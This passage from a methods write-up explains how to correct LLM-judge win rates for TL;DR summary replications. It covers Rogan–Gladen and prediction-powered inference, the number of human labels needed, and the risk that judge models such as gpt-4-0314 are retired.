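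The formula is tempting because a replicator could measure $s$ and $t$ once and reuse them for every new policy. But suppose we apply the DPO rates to the SFT model, which GPT-4 gave a 32% win rate against the same opponent. Without rounding $s$ and $t$, the corrected figure is

$$h = \frac{0.32 + 0.655 - 1}{0.681 + 0.655 - 1} \approx -7.5\%$$

A judge with $t$ at 0.655 would prefer a policy's summaries about 34.5% of the time even if people never did, so a result of 32% is impossible unless the judge's rates have changed.

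Using the SFT model's rates for DPO gives a win rate of 84%, which is 26 points above the volunteers' figure but, unlike a negative win rate, is not obviously wrong. For DPO's main result, a 61% win rate against the references, the DPO rates give 79% and the SFT rates give 97%. Neither set of rates comes from a comparison with the references, so there is no reason to trust either answer.

Fiedler recommends comparing $J = s + t - 1$ between models before sharing a correction, but warns that similar values are necessary, not sufficient. In the volunteer study, $J$ was 0.34 for DPO and 0.35 for PPO at temperature 1, yet applying DPO's rates to that PPO policy's 12% gives an impossible −67%. The $J$ values were close only because one policy had a much lower $s$ and a much higher $t$ than the other. A replicator should therefore compare $s$ and $t$ separately.

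Using the same judge error rates for both models can also make a wrong comparison worse. In Fiedler's biology test, the raw verdicts put the better model 12.7 points behind, and a shared Rogan–Gladen correction widened that gap to 33 points. In the mathematics test, the two models were almost equally accurate and $J$ did not differ clearly between them, yet the shared correction still produced a significant gap.

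Even with rates from the right matchup, the correction is imprecise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the variance of the corrected win rate as

$$\frac{1}{(s+t-1)^2}\left[\frac{j(1-j)}{n} + \frac{(1-h)^2\,t(1-t)}{m_0} + \frac{h^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs that only the judge labeled, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of pairs on which human raters chose the policy and the opponent, respectively. More verdicts from the judge shrink only the first term. With the 272 human judgments of DPO and unlimited GPT-4 verdicts, the standard error would be about 8.5 points. Averaging the human judgments alone gives a standard error of 3 points.

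Lee, Zeng and colleagues also worked out when the correction works better than using the same labels for a purely human evaluation. If the judge is equally accurate in both directions, it must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favorable case of a 50% win rate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close, and GPT-4.1 mini met the threshold on the easier AlpacaEval data. For TL;DR summaries, a judge would fall just short, because agreement with a single trained labeler has a ceiling of 84%.

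A very small sample of human labels can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to judge whether recommended titles belonged to a catalog. On its movie data, only three human labels were available for estimating $t$, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate and can let them differ between regions of the output. That would help if, for example, a judge were less accurate on long summaries, but the replicator would still have to find out how its accuracy varied.

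### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need $s$ or $t$. The replicator runs the judge on a large set of comparisons, has people judge a random sample from the same matchup, and adds the average difference between people and judge to the judge's win rate:

$$\hat h = j_{\text{large}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(y_i - z_i)$$

For each of the $m$ human-labeled pairs, $y_i$ is 1 if the person chose the policy's summary and 0 otherwise, and $z_i$ records the judge's choice in the same way.

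Suppose a judge gives a policy a 66% win rate over 6,000 comparisons with the references. People then judge 300 further pairs, which the judge also scores:

| | Judge chose the policy | Judge chose the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Person chose the policy | 156 | 24 |
| Person chose the reference | 48 | 72 |

On these pairs, people chose the policy 60% of the time and the judge chose it 68% of the time. The average difference is −8 points, so the corrected win rate is 58%.

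Plain PPI gives the judge full weight, which is too much when the judge is often wrong. A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human average and uses only part of the judge's information:

$$\hat h_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,(j_{\text{large}} - \bar z)$$

Here $\bar y$ and $\bar z$ are the human and judge averages on the 300 pairs. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how strongly the judge's choices correlate with people's, and is about 0.49 here. The judge's win rate was 2 points lower on the large set than on the sample, so the estimate is $60 - 0.49 \times 2 \approx 59\%$.

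| Method | Estimated win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 66.0% | 0.6 points, ignoring bias |
| People alone | 60.0% | 2.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 55.7% | 5.4 points |
| Plain PPI | 58.0% | 2.9 points |
| Tuned PPI | 59.0% | 2.5 points |

The judge agreed with people on 76% of these pairs, but plain PPI is slightly less precise than using the human labels alone. Tuned PPI is as precise as about 390 human labels without the judge, so it saves about 90 labels.

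Chen and colleagues proved that, with large samples, plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, and that no standard estimator improves on optimally tuned PPI when the outcomes are binary. Lee, Zeng and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen because PPI becomes biased if the policy's win rate differs between the human sample and the full set. Rogan–Gladen tolerates such a shift as long as $s$ and $t$ stay the same. Tuned PPI is the better choice for summarization because $s$ and $t$ change between policies, while a replicator can prevent the shift in win rate by choosing the human sample at random.

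Tuned PPI can still give inaccurate estimates when the judge is bad. In Fiedler's biology test, it ranked the right model first but estimated that model's lead at about 15 points, when the true lead was 4.8.

### Collecting the human sample

The random sample has to come from the policies being compared, generated with the same settings as the summaries the judge compared. Raters shouldn't know which policy wrote a summary or which summary the judge chose. The labeling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulled people's answers toward it.

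Ratings from untrained volunteers would estimate what similar readers prefer, but matching the 2020 standard would require training closer to OpenAI's. Each rater should judge some pairs from every matchup, so that differences between raters aren't mistaken for differences between policies.

At a win rate near 50%, about 380 human judgments give a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points. Comparing two policies by their separate win rates against the reference summaries takes many more. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 2.8B and 6.9B online DPO policies had win rates of 74.6% and 79.6%. If human raters produced the same rates, about 560 judgments per policy, or 1,100 in total, would be needed for the difference to equal two standard errors.

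Having people compare the two policies directly would be much cheaper. Based on the odds implied by the two win rates, the larger policy should win about 57% of the time, and around 200 judgments would distinguish that from 50%. A direct comparison also avoids any preference the raters or the judge might have for or against the Reddit authors' style.

The reported interval should cover the uncertainty from both the judge's verdicts and the human sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a Rogan–Gladen correction. It resampled papers, keeping all the data from each paper together, and drew new values of $s$ and $t$ to reflect its small labeled sample. It recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times this way and took the middle 95% of the results. For summaries, a replicator could resample posts, keep all judgments of each post together, and recompute the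 PPI estimate each time. With few raters, the interval will still be too narrow unless the procedure also resamples the raters.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues proved that any unbiased correction can save at most a fraction $\rho^2$ of the human labels a replicator would need for the same precision without a judge, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's choices and people's.

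We can estimate that limit for GPT-4 from the win rates and agreement rates in the volunteer study:

| Policy compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Labels saved at most, simple prompt (S) | Labels saved at most, prompt C |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 17% | 11% |
| SFT model, temperature 0.25 | 29% | 33% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 21% | 17% |

These figures are rough, but S does better than C in two of the three matchups, even though C gave more accurate raw win rates overall. Correcting the win rate with human labels removes a judge's average error, so a replicator who plans to do this should choose the prompt whose choices correlate best with people's, even if it is more biased.

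Disagreement between people also limits how many human labels a judge can save. Near a 50% win rate, a judge that agreed with trained labelers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other, would save about 21% of the labels. The best possible judge would save about 46%. Better language models cannot raise that limit, because the remaining variation comes from people disagreeing about the same pair of summaries.

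Dorner and colleagues derive another limit for strong policies. If the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the policy's true score, no unbiased method can save more than half the labels. This limit applies, for example, when a judge with 75% agreement evaluates a policy that people prefer to the references 78% of the time. In their tests on MT-Bench, using GPT-4 as the judge always saved less than half the labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

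Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final choices helped somewhat in the MMLU tests. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that averaging a judge's probabilities was more accurate than taking its top answer in 92 of 120 cases. PPI works with any numeric score from the judge, so a replicator can use the probabilities directly.

These limits apply to the final, corrected win rate. A judge can save far more labor during development, when a researcher wants to roughly compare fifty training runs before paying for human judgments of two or three.

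### Tests for replacing people

The leave-one-out test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 shared items. It leaves out each person in turn and calculates the share of items on which the model agrees with the others at least as well as that person does, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus $\varepsilon$, an allowance for the model's lower cost. The researchers set $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people after a correction for multiple tests.

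None of six models passed on SummEval's news summaries with a plain prompt, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed when the prompt included four worked examples. The examples may have helped because SummEval asks for scores from 1 to 5, and examples can teach a model how people use the scale. They made little difference on MT-Bench, where judges choose between two conversations, and no model passed there. Worked examples also didn't help PaLM 2 on TL;DR pairs.

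Passing the test would still be weak support for a TL;DR win rate. Suppose trained labelers agree with each other 73% of the time and a judge agrees with them only 64%. With three labelers, the judge would trail a labeler by 9 points on the test's measure, so with $\varepsilon$ at 0.15 it would pass given enough items. The test also doesn't measure which policy the judge's mistakes favor, so a judge could pass and still report the wrong winner. The test makes more sense as a way to reject poor judges before collecting the larger human sample.

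### Do newer judges and bias fixes help with summaries?

*Judging the Judges* compared nine strategies for reducing bias in five judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement with people on MT-Bench, 71.0%, when the prompt combined a scoring rubric with step-by-step reasoning and the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. The same strategy raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro weren't statistically significant. Flash costs about $0.001 per evaluation, so judging 6,000 pairs would cost around $6, and nearly all of the budget would go to human labels.

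The largest bias in that study, a preference for Markdown formatting, may not matter much for TL;DR, because one- or two-sentence summaries rarely have headings or bullet points. On pairs with the same content, four of the five judges chose the Markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. TL;DR summaries can still differ in style, since Reddit authors often write in fragments, but the study didn't test those differences.

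If the judge is an open-weight model, a replicator can also train a classifier on its internal activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that such a classifier helped most where length strongly predicted the human label. On benchmarks where length was a weak predictor, the classifier improved on the judge's raw verdict by about 1 to 6 points. OpenAI's labelers chose the longer of two summaries from the same policy only 54% to 57% of the time, so the gain in a replication would probably be small too.

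Correcting a judge's known bias toward a feature can make the judge worse if that feature also correlates with real quality. In simulations of ranking tasks, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correction stopped helping once this correlation passed a threshold that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending mainly on the size of the bias and the number of candidates. Correcting for summary length carries this risk because length may also correlate with quality.

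Panels of judges have a mixed record. In *The Alternative Annotator Test*, taking the majority label from several models and prompts did no better than one model with worked examples. A panel can cancel mistakes that its members make independently, but not a preference they share. The three win rates that Ono and colleagues' judges gave the same 1B policy average 60.7%, but nothing suggests that people would have agreed with that number. The 35-point spread between the judges is more useful, because a replicator can see from it that human judgments are necessary.

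None of these studies tested recent judges on TL;DR summaries with fresh human labels. A specialized judge trained on the 2020 comparisons would need the same test. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether trained judges remain reliable as the models they evaluate change.

### When the judge is no longer available

Rafailov and colleagues named the exact version of their judge, gpt-4-0314, but a replicator can probably no longer use it. Make, a company that connects software services, reported in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that OpenAI was withdrawing the model on that date. A user reported in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that two other GPT-4 versions in the same batch were already unavailable. OpenAI defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests through its standard API.

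Make told customers that it would send their gpt-4-0314 requests to GPT-4.1, even where the old name still appeared in a menu. A replicator using such a service could report results from "GPT-4" without noticing that the judge had changed. Logging the model name returned with each response would help catch this.

The evidence about retirement is less direct for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the judge in the Pythia replication. Microsoft's *model retirements* page listed November 11, 2025 as the retirement date for version 0125 on its Azure cloud service. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026), an outside guide, included gpt-3.5-turbo among the models OpenAI would retire later in 2026. Switching to a newer OpenAI model only postpones the problem, since a thread title on OpenAI's forum gives January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

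Open-weight judges avoid this because anyone can keep a copy. A replicator could use one to compare summaries from OpenAI's released 1.3B policy and supervised baseline and from the Pythia checkpoints, with the same posts, prompt and generation settings for every model. If the 6.9B policies still ranked above the 1B ones, the ranking would no longer depend on OpenAI's judges. A smaller gap would show that the size of the gain depends on the judge, but it would not show which judge agrees more closely with human raters.

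Human labels on those summaries could answer that, and they would remain useful when the judge changes. Fiedler points out that researchers can check a new judge without collecting new human labels by running it on pairs people have already judged. To make that possible, replicators should publish the summaries, each human choice and each of the judge's verdicts.
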